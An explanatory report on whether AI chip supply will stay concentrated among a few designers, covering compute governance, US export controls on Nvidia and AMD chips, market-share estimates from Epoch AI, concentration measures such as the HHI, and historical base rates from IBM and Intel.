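# Forecasting Whether AI Chip Supply Will Stay in a Few Hands

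## Why a few chip suppliers make AI governance cheap

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips called AI accelerators, or AI chips. They do the arithmetic needed to train an AI model (fit it to large amounts of data) and then to run it for users. The companies that build the most capable models install tens of thousands of these chips in data centres. A handful of firms design most of the chips, and even fewer own factories that can make them.

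The small number of chip suppliers matters for AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and norms through which societies steer how AI is developed and used. A government that wants to know who holds large amounts of computing power, or to keep it from someone, can start with a few suppliers instead of thousands of users. The United States has taken this approach since 2022 to restrict chip sales to China. Whether any government could still do this in 2036 depends on how many firms supply the chips by then.

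### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs chips and owns the designs, but it runs no chip factory. In its annual report to US regulators, Nvidia (2026) names the firms that do the rest. The design goes first to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Nvidia uses Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, using extreme-ultraviolet light for the finest patterns, a process called EUV lithography. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the EUV machines.

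A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory in one unit; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The research group Epoch AI tracks wafers, packaging and memory in its *AI chip components documentation*. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the finished products, server makers build them into machines, and cloud companies install the machines in data centres. Most AI developers rent time on the chips from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of owning them.

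Nvidia sells merchant chips, which any buyer may purchase. Google's TPU is a custom chip designed mainly for Google's own data centres. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture, while its design partner Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. TSMC also makes Nvidia's chips, so both companies depend on the same foundry even though their chips have different designers.

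### Four properties of computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the standard argument for governing AI through its chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They also argued that a government with control over chips can better see who is developing what, influence who develops it, and respond when someone breaks a rule.

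Detectability means that large-scale AI is hard to hide. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limits. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite image of the roof doesn't show what the computers underneath are calculating.

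Chips are excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using them. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a seller can refuse a buyer. Algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone who has downloaded a published method can copy it with almost no effort. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Chips are quantifiable. Officials can count them, and each chip has a rated speed in operations per second, a memory capacity and a rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, so a rule can set a numerical limit. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

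Sastry and colleagues call the AI chip supply chain concentrated because a few firms dominate several key steps. TSMC dominates manufacturing, ASML dominates lithography and, when they wrote, Nvidia dominated design, with more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Supply is also inelastic, meaning that it responds slowly even when buyers offer much more money. EUV lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer whom the existing suppliers turn away cannot expect new suppliers to appear within a few months.

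Concentration differs in kind from its three companions. Chips would still draw power, sit in one place and have a rated speed if a hundred companies designed them. How many companies do so is a fact about an industry at a particular time, and Sastry and colleagues caution that it could change. They also describe it as a key factor that enhances the other properties, and the ways in which it does so are not hard to trace:

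- **Detection.** Searching for buildings is one way to find chips. Sales records are another, and with few suppliers a regulator can add up nearly all production and then ask where any missing chips went.
- **Exclusion.** After a sale, keeping a chip from a banned user depends on every later owner. Before the sale it depends on one seller, and a refusal has force only if the buyer has nowhere else to go.
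- **Measurement.** A few product lines mean a few sets of specifications to check and compare. Dozens of unlike designs would give each supplier room to argue that the official yardstick misjudges its chip.

### What "cheap" means

Governing AI through chip suppliers takes less work when a few firms supply a large share of all AI chips, because a government has fewer parties to bargain with, inspect and hold to a rule. Suppose that three designers account for nine tenths of new computing power. Officials then need to negotiate with three firms, audit their sales records and be able to threaten each one credibly. With thirty designers, the work grows about tenfold, and probably more, because any firm outside the rule can pick up the sales that the others have to refuse.

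Data centres are the obvious alternative place to apply a rule, and there are fairly few large ones. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of around 140 worldwide with a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An inspectorate could manage that many, but it is still many times the number of major chip designers, and it excludes every smaller site.

This meaning of cheap excludes what a rule costs the firms that obey it, which can run to billions of dollars. It also assumes that the government has authority over the suppliers. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD are American companies, so Washington has direct authority over both. It has also extended its authority to factories abroad. In 2020, for example, the Commerce Department applied US export controls to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional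 Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

More ambitious proposals depend on the same few suppliers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. One of their open research questions is how to identify the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and ensure that they "remain relevant". If more suppliers emerge at those bottlenecks, such plans will become harder to carry out, and perhaps impossible.

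### The export rules of 2022 to 2025

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export two chips to China or Russia: the A100, then its leading AI chip, and the forthcoming H100. This stopped unlicensed sales of the leading chip to both countries before any general regulation on AI chips existed. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) quotes the requirement from Nvidia's regulatory filing. Global Trade Alert's *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia* classifies the measure as "firm-specific". AMD faced restrictions too. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported Nvidia's warning that it could lose up to $400 million in sales.

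The general regulation followed in October. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, it combined a limit on a chip's total processing power with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips. The second limit mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of its products for the Chinese market that kept most of the computing ability but had slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Epoch AI estimates that the two chips brought in about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until late 2023.

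In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap. It dropped the test of link speed, extended controls to some chips with a third of the earlier processing limit, and added a test of performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

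Nvidia announced the H20, which had fewer processing cores than the H100 but kept fast memory, and began shipping it in February 2024. Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that about a million shipped that year. The government did not tell Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence until 9 April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the notice, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Policy has shifted several times since. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia stopped shipping even licensed chips to China in November 2026.

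The April 2025 requirement also covered AMD's MI308 chip. When it came into force, Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion and AMD $800 million, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*. Nvidia's part is about 87 percent of the two firms' total. Expected losses are a rough guide to computing power, and the total leaves out smaller suppliers, but the figures support the point that four Nvidia products (the A100, H100, A800 and H800), and later a fifth (the H20), account for most of the American AI chips that the rules kept from China.

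The rules controlled chip sales more reliably than they achieved their purpose. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s that it could buy legally. The H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months before it was banned. Officials had set the limit in the wrong place and were slow to move it, and having more suppliers would not have made either mistake less likely. Evasion is a separate problem. CSIS describes smuggling operations with single orders above $100 million, and IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies (pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) from TSMC. So even a rule that binds the world's most important foundry depends on how well the foundry knows its customers.

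### Whether a dominant supplier is harder to govern

The main objection to relying on concentration is that a dominant supplier such as Nvidia has the money and the motive to resist or shape rules. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and that the chips it made for China accounted for around 15 percent of sales in the periods when it could legally export them. In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia complains that export controls have harmed its competitive position and helped its rivals, calls one proposed licensing scheme "complex and burdensome", and warns against a bill in Congress that would limit the president's freedom to loosen the controls.

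There are signs that such pressure works. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Washington licensed the H20 in August 2025 after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people as saying that the head of the export control bureau later pressed staff to speed up approvals for the more powerful H200. Neither report proves that Nvidia's influence was decisive, since the administration had its own trade aims. Sastry and colleagues note the related risk of regulatory capture, in which established firms may help write licensing rules that keep newcomers out.

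Breaking up the market, however, would not remove the motive to design chips that fall just under export limits, because chip companies of any size do this when the limits would otherwise keep them out of a large market. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that Intel, a minor supplier of AI chips, released a cut-down accelerator for China within months of the first controls, as Nvidia did, and that the October 2023 rules appeared to ban Intel's chip too. AMD also tuned products to fall just below the limits. Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, reportedly did the same, and the Congressional Research Service says it recalculated its chips' features to stay under the 2022 thresholds.

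Many suppliers would also be harder to monitor than a few. The evidence is indirect, because no government has yet had to police a market with dozens of important accelerator designers. The nearest comparison is the US effort to control Chinese chip firms one at a time through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. The Commerce Department added 140 names in December 2024 and 42 more in March 2025. CSIS found that several manufacturers with ties to Huawei had still operated for years under few or no restrictions, because officials could not easily tell which companies belonged to its network. Those firms had reasons to hide their ownership that an American chip designer would not have, so the comparison probably overstates the difficulty. It still gives some idea of how much more work it takes to control hundreds of firms than to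 send one notice to Nvidia, as the US government did in August 2022.

The objection still has some force. A supplier with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue would probably find it harder to get a president's attention, and a government facing many such firms might write a stricter rule but struggle to apply it. Concentration makes a government's decision easier to carry out, but it may also make that decision harder to reach or easier to reverse.

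## Defining the forecast and measuring concentration today

Whether AI chip supply will stay in a few hands depends partly on what counts as supply. Based on Epoch AI's sales estimates, Nvidia received about 79 percent of spending on AI chips between July and September 2025, supplied about 64 percent of the new computing power, and shipped about 42 percent of the chips. Comparing its share of spending one year with its share of computing power the next could make Nvidia appear to be losing ground when nothing had changed.

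### Questions that forecasters can score

Forecasters can score a prediction only if people who disagree about it today would later agree on whether it came true. "Chip supply will stay concentrated" is too vague for that, so a forecaster has to specify a layer of the supply chain, a market, a measure of concentration and a date.

Chip design is the natural layer to start with, because American export rules have mostly targeted designers' products. The number of designers could grow while TSMC still made nearly all their chips, so foundries, packaging and memory need separate questions. A forecaster also has to decide who counts as the designer when two firms share the work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components counts TPUs as Google's and Trainium chips as Amazon's, although Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip help to develop them. That choice makes little difference while Google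 accounts for most of Broadcom's custom-chip business. But if Broadcom were producing chips for six companies in 2031, a count of designers would show six suppliers, while a count of the firms that place orders with TSMC might show one.

The forecast can define the market as the whole world or as the world without China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and production data to estimate that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72 percent is in the United States. A market without China should include all chips installed outside China, whoever designed them. If it included only chips from non-Chinese designers, Huawei could sell widely in Asia and the Gulf without affecting the result, even though those sales would directly weaken American control.

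Computing power is the best measure for this purpose because governments want to know who can train and run large models. The forecast dates are 2028, 2031 and 2036. For 2028, forecasters can use products and contracts that companies have already announced, but they can hardly do so for 2036.

These choices turn the vague question into three precise ones, each about the chips delivered in one calendar year:

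- Will the largest designer supply more than half of the new AI computing power?
- Will the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of new AI computing power be above 2,500?
- Will five or fewer designers together supply 90 percent of it?

With three dates and two markets, that makes 18 questions. The limits are partly arbitrary. Five is roughly the number of firms an agency could negotiate with one by one, and 2,500 is the index value for four firms of equal size. A common way to grade the answers is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

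### The HHI and the 90 percent count

The HHI adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this interpretation to the economist Adelman in 1969. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms.

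The HHI squares each firm's share, which gives the largest firm most of the weight, so it can mislead readers about how hard a market is to govern. A market in which one firm has 70 percent and thirty others have 1 percent each has an HHI of 4,930. A market split evenly among three firms is much less concentrated by this index, with an HHI of 3,333. But a government that wanted to reach 90 percent of supply would need to deal with 21 firms in the first market and only three in the second.

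The 90 percent count measures that workload directly. It is the smallest number of suppliers whose combined share reaches 90 percent. Its weakness is that a small change in shares near the threshold can add or remove a whole firm. Using both measures guards against the weaknesses of each.

Neither the HHI nor the 90 percent count depends on who the suppliers are. If Nvidia and Huawei swapped market shares, both measures would stay the same, but the US government would lose most of its direct authority over the market. Forecasts of concentration therefore also need to include where the leading firms are based.

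### New chips and installed chips

A supplier's flow share is its share of the computing power sold in a period, and its stock share is its share of all installed computing power. A licence requirement on sales applies to the flow, whereas a rule on existing chips, such as a duty to register them, has to cover the stock.

A supplier's share of installed computing power can differ a good deal from its share of new supply, but not for long when the industry grows quickly. Epoch AI fitted a trend to chip sales from 2022 to 2025 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Suppose installed computing power starts a year at 100 units and grows 3.3 times, and nobody retires a chip. At the end of the year, 230 of the 330 units, or about 70 percent, are new. A supplier that started with 65 units and supplied half of the new ones has added 115 and now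 has 180. Its share of the installed total has fallen from 65 to 54.5 percent.

In general, if S is the opening stock share, F the flow share and g the growth factor, the closing stock share is:

(S + (g − 1) × F) / g

The gap between the two shares is therefore divided by g each year if the flow share holds steady. In the example, a gap of 15 points becomes one of 4.5. Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that pace the same supplier would end the year with 56 percent. If growth fell to 1.3 times a year in the 2030s, it would end the year with 61.5 percent, and its stock share would still look high for years after it had lost half of the new market. Retiring old chips would shorten the lag, because a disproportionate share of them would come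 from the old leader.

The three forecast questions use flow for this reason. Shares of the existing stock should be reported alongside them to show how much of the world's computing power a past policy could still reach.

### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Chip companies seldom publish the number of chips they sell, so researchers have to work it out from other figures. The most detailed public attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that database describes a calculation in five steps:

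1. **Revenue.** Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing from networking. Epoch AI starts with the computing part, which came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and deducts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services.
2. **Product mix.** Executives' remarks to investors show roughly how the revenue divides among chips. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, brought in nearly 70 percent of computing revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025.
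3. **Price.** Press reports and analysts' estimates give a range for each chip, for example $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300, a later Blackwell model.
4. **Units.** Revenue from a chip divided by its price gives the number sold.
5. **Computing power.** Epoch AI divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. The result is a total in H100-equivalents.

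About $23 billion of B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025, at roughly $43,000 per chip, comes to 541,000 chips. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total is 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was about 8 percent high on Hopper and 15 percent low on Blackwell. Measured in H100-equivalents, and assuming every Blackwell is as fast as a B200, the model's total is about 7 percent below the total implied by Huang's figures. Nvidia's true share may therefore be slightly higher than the published estimates.

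The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than the Blackwell one, because Epoch AI's adjustments to its Hopper prices made close agreement likely. Epoch AI set those prices a little higher partly because of Huang's figures. Its *Changelog* records another upward adjustment in January 2026, after fixing a software bug had raised its Hopper estimate above the number Nvidia had disclosed.

Evidence for the other designers is thinner, and Epoch AI treats each one differently:

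- **Google.** Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, and custom accelerators made up about 65 percent of it. Epoch AI attributes some $12 billion to Google. It then estimates what each TPU costs to make, from the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and adds a gross margin for Broadcom of around 60 percent to get the price.
- **Amazon.** In February 2026 the company said that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI now relies mainly on that number.
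- **AMD.** The company said that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. It does not usually separate them from its other data-centre processors, so Epoch AI infers the split for most quarters.
- **Huawei.** Estimates of its 2025 output run from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI's best estimate is close to the upper figure.

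Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate, and its revisions have been large. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing power in Google's TPUs by 36 percent. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The database counts chips delivered to customers, including some that wait months to be installed in a data centre, and does not account for retired chips.

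The H100-equivalent is based on peak speed, which leaves out memory and the links between chips, though both affect how fast a model runs. Epoch AI's data count Nvidia's H20 for China as 0.15 of an H100, yet it sold for about $12,000, roughly half the price of an H100. Its fast memory, which helps when a trained model is answering users, explains part of that price, and scarcity in China may explain some of it too. Epoch AI has since published an Inference Performance Index that takes memory and communication into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A question about 2036 also needs a rule in case 8-bit arithmetic goes out of use. A reasonable rule is to switch to whichever number format most AI developers use by then.

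### Shares by designer

Nvidia delivered 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about three times as many as Google, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Adding that quarter's figures to Epoch AI's figures for earlier quarters, with the corrected figure for Trainium2, gives a stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year.

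| Designer | New computing power, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Flow share, Q4 2025 | Stock share, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 67% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 18% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 6% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 3% |
| **HHI** | | **about 4,800** | **about 4,900** |
| **90 percent count** | | **3** | **3** |

An HHI of 4,800 is about what a market split between two equal firms would have. Nvidia's squared share accounts for almost nine tenths of it, so forecasting the index largely means forecasting Nvidia's share. Excluding Huawei, which sells mostly in China, raises the flow HHI to about 5,100. Nvidia and Google then supply 89.8 percent, 0.2 points short of 90 percent, so it still takes three firms to reach that threshold.

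Errors in the data affect the 90 percent count more than the HHI. If Google's true figure for the quarter were 1.5 times the estimate, the HHI would be about 4,400. If the estimate were 1.5 times the true figure, the HHI would be 5,300. Both values are far above 2,500. The count is more likely to change because the table omits some designers. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100, and Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq also make accelerators. Epoch AI believes that the missing designers hold less than 10 percent of the stock. Its finding that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 supports this. But if the missing firms supplied even 3 percent of new computing power, the count would rise from three to four. At 10 percent,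 the count would reach five and the HHI would fall to about 3,900.

Nvidia's share of new computing power was about 65 percent in both 2024 and 2025, based on the sum of the quarterly estimates. Google's share rose from 14 to 21 percent, while AMD's fell from 11 to 5 percent. Nvidia's share of the total stock of computing power declined from about 70 to 67 percent during 2025, close to what the formula predicts for a stock that roughly tripled.

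Evidence for 2026 is less complete. In November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three fifths. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. If total sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, they reached about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter. Google's share would then be about 22 percent, almost the same as at the end of 2025, so Google appears to be keeping pace with the market. If total sales grew more slowly, its share would be higher.

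### Why other sources put Nvidia near 85 percent

Market reports often give Nvidia a much larger share. Akimitsu, for example, cites analysts' estimates that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2025, again with the corrected Trainium2 figure, make it possible to see where such numbers come from:

| Designer | Share of spending | Share of computing power | Share of chips |
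|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 79% | 64% | 42% |
| Google | 7% | 21% | 32% |
| Amazon | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Huawei | 7% | 4% | 8% |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| **HHI** | **about 6,300** | **about 4,600** | **about 3,000** |
| **90 percent count** | **3** | **3** | **4** |

Nvidia's profit margin explains most of the difference between the first two columns. A B200 costs around $6,400 to make, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Amazon, which owns the Trainium2 design, pays about $4,000 per chip. Per H100-equivalent, Trainium2 costs Amazon about $6,000, while Nvidia's chip costs buyers about $15,000. A dollar spent on Nvidia chips therefore buys less computing power on paper, so Nvidia's share in dollars overstates its share of the world's computing power.

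Many market reports also leave out chips that their designers don't sell. In 2025 Google rented out time on its TPUs but did not sell them, so they may not appear in a table of that year's accelerator sales. Removing Google and Amazon raises Nvidia's share of spending from 79 to 87 percent, very close to the figure Akimitsu cites. Removing Huawei as well raises it to 95 percent. Sastry and colleagues' figure of more than 90 percent also leaves out TPUs, because it covers only graphics chips.

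An investor has good reason to prefer the revenue figure because it shows who earns the money. Merchant sales matter to a start-up that has to buy its chips. Neither measure suits a government that wants to know how much computing power is outside Nvidia's customer list.

### Concentration in other layers

Chip design is one of several layers, and the others may matter more if more companies design chips. Akimitsu calculated the HHI for markets from minerals to AI models, mostly with 2025 data. The table below also shows what each index counts.

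| Market | What the index counts | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | Firms | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 57% | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| CoWoS packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
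| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography machines | Firms | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerators | Firms | 86% | not given |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from AI models back towards raw materials. The broad pattern is believable, and the numbers for memory and lithography are easy to defend. Memory has only three makers, and an HHI of 4,174 fits shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent. In lithography, a sole supplier such as ASML scores 10,000 by definition.

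The comparison is less reliable where the index switches from firms to countries. A country with 90 percent of a market may contain dozens of competing companies, and a foreign government cannot deal with them as it would with one supplier. In Akimitsu's figures for AI models, the index is around 500 when calculated by the organisations that produce leading models and about 5,500 when calculated by their home countries. For AI chips, the HHI for the last quarter of 2025 is about 4,800 by designer. It is about 9,400 by the designer's home country, because American firms supplied 97 percent of the computing power. Part of the steep rise towards minerals comes from this change of unit.

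The index also depends on how each market is defined. Akimitsu argues that the usual dispute over market boundaries is already settled for these layers, because each is a step that a user cannot avoid. This is true of EUV lithography for the finest chips. It is harder to accept for packaging, since CoWoS is by definition TSMC's process. The more narrowly packaging is defined, the closer TSMC's share must come to 100 percent, and a rival method that did the same job could gain customers without affecting the index. For cloud computing, the index uses cloud infrastructure revenue as what Akimitsu labels a proxy for computing power. This revenue is less concentrated than ownership of AI chips, since Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers hold 71 percent of AI computing power.

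The missing value for AI accelerators is the most important one here. An 86 percent share implies an HHI of at least 7,400, which would make chip design almost as concentrated as packaging. Measured by computing power, with custom chips included, chip design is much closer to memory. Whether custom chips belong in the market depends on who is asking. For Google, TPUs are a substitute for Nvidia chips because it can run its models on either. But for years, companies that wanted to own their hardware could not buy TPUs. A regulator trying to account for the world's computing power has to include both kinds of chip.

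### False verdicts of erosion and persistence

A poorly chosen measure can make a stable market look as if it is becoming less concentrated. Suppose that in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia had cut all its prices by 40 percent and every designer had still shipped the same chips. Nvidia's share of spending would have dropped from 79 to 69 percent and the HHI from about 6,300 to 5,000, but a government's ability to control AI chips would not have changed.

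A change in contracts can have a similar effect. In 2026, Google began to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. In a table limited to merchant chips, those TPUs appear as new competition, even if Google would otherwise have made the same number for its own data centres.

Single quarters are also unreliable. If the market grew steadily, Google's share fell from 22 percent at the end of 2025 to about 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, then returned to 22 percent in the third. Product cycles probably explain much of this. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin generation by July 2026, so figures from that summer may understate its position. Figures for whole calendar years smooth out most of these swings.

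The opposite mistake, thinking a market has stayed the same when it has changed, is more dangerous for a government that relies on a few suppliers. If buyers replaced half of their purchases from each of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei with chips of their own design, Nvidia's share of merchant spending would remain at 87 percent, because all three sellers would have shrunk equally. But its share of new computing power would have fallen from 64 to 32 percent, and an official who followed only the merchant figure would miss the change.

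Revisions to the data can produce either error. Amazon supplied about 9 percent of new computing power in 2025 under the old Trainium2 estimate, but about 5 percent under the corrected one. A forecaster who compared the old figure for 2025 with a corrected one for 2026 might report a sharp fall in Amazon's share that came only from the revision. The forecast questions should therefore use the latest edition of the data available twelve months after the forecast year ends, and any comparison with an earlier year should take both figures from that edition. The question about five designers needs the most care because today's count could be anywhere from three to five, depending on how much the untracked firms supply. A single newcomer, or a better estimate of the existing firms' supply, might be enough to change the answer.

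## How long dominant chip suppliers have lasted in the past

Nvidia supplied about 65 percent of new AI computing power in 2025, and the first forecast question is whether the largest designer will still supply more than half in 2028, 2031 and 2036. A sensible starting point is how often earlier suppliers in a similar position lost their majority (the base rate). IBM and Intel both faced serious rivals for years before they lost much market share, so news of a strong competitor is, by itself, weak evidence that the leader will lose its majority.

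### Leaders in design

From the 1960s, large organisations ran their business on mainframes, big central computers made mostly by IBM. The Chip Letter's *How Big was IBM?* puts IBM's share at 70 to 80 percent in that decade, and The Shape of Code's *Analyzing mainframe data in light of the IBM antitrust cases* (2023) puts it above 70 percent across the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1970s, companies such as Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi began selling machines that could run IBM's software. This competition reduced IBM's share by roughly ten points, to between 60 and 70 percent by the start of the 1980s.

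The worse damage to IBM came from outside the mainframe market, so anyone who counted only mainframes would have thought its lead was secure. Bresnahan (1996) found that smaller computers were largely irrelevant to the central computing of large organisations until the late 1980s and early 1990s, when networks of them began to do the same work. Time reported that IBM's mainframe business fell 10 percent in one year, when mainframes still brought in 42 percent of the company's revenue and about 60 percent of its profit.

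Intel mainly sells general-purpose processors (CPUs), including the ones that run servers. Its rival AMD sells chips that run the same programs because they use the same instruction set, x86. AMD has challenged Intel in servers twice. Its share was about 5 percent in 2004, a year after it launched its Opteron chip, according to The Next Platform, and peaked at 26.2 percent in the second quarter of 2006, according to CRN's *AMD Nears A Quarter Of x86 CPU Market Share*. AMD then lost nearly all of that share. TrendForce's *x86 Processors Continues to Corner Server Market in 2017* (2017) projected that Intel would ship 99 percent of that year's x86 server chips. AMD has gone further in its second challenge, reaching 35.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analyst firm Mercury Research reported in Lilly's *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In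 Desktop Market* (2026).

| Period | Intel's share of x86 server chips | AMD's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about 95% | about 5% |
| Q2 2006 | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| 2017 (projected) | 99% | 1% |
| Q3 2024 | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 72.8% | 27.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 64.5% | 35.5% |

These are shares of chips shipped. A separate count in Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) puts AMD at 34.1 percent for the latest quarter, which is close. AMD's share of server x86 revenue was higher, at 46.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* (2026). The two firms' server figures also aren't directly comparable, because Intel's include processors for networking and storage equipment in data centres and AMD's don't. Counting both firms the same way gives Intel 53.6 percent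 of x86 server chips in the second quarter of 2026 instead of 65.5 percent, according to CRN's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*.

These figures exclude the processors that cloud companies such as Amazon design for themselves using an instruction set licensed from the British company Arm. CRN's *‘Surge’ In Nvidia Grace CPUs Contributes To Record Arm Market Share Estimate* gives Mercury's estimate of Arm's share of server processors in early 2025 as 13.2 percent, with a warning that the error could be large. Even if Arm's share has not grown since, Intel's like-for-like 53.6 percent of x86 chips is only 46.5 percent of all server processors (0.536 × 0.868). On the standard count, Intel keeps a majority of all server processors until Arm's share reaches about 22 percent.

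It is hard to tell whether Arm has got that far. Wang (2026), in *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*, reported the company's own claim about the largest cloud firms, which is weak evidence about other buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue* covers the whole market, but expensive AI systems push up Arm's share of revenue, and x86 still leads in units. Intel probably either has just lost its majority of server processors or is close to losing it.

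Graphics cards for personal computers, Nvidia's original business, show no such decline. Nvidia and its rival ATI, which AMD bought in 2006, traded the lead during the 2000s, but Nvidia has held a majority since roughly 2011. Its share rose from 84 percent in late 2024 to 94 percent a year later, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market* (2026). The latest figure comes from Jon Peddie Research's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased*, which shows Nvidia gaining 1.6 points in the fourth quarter of 2025.

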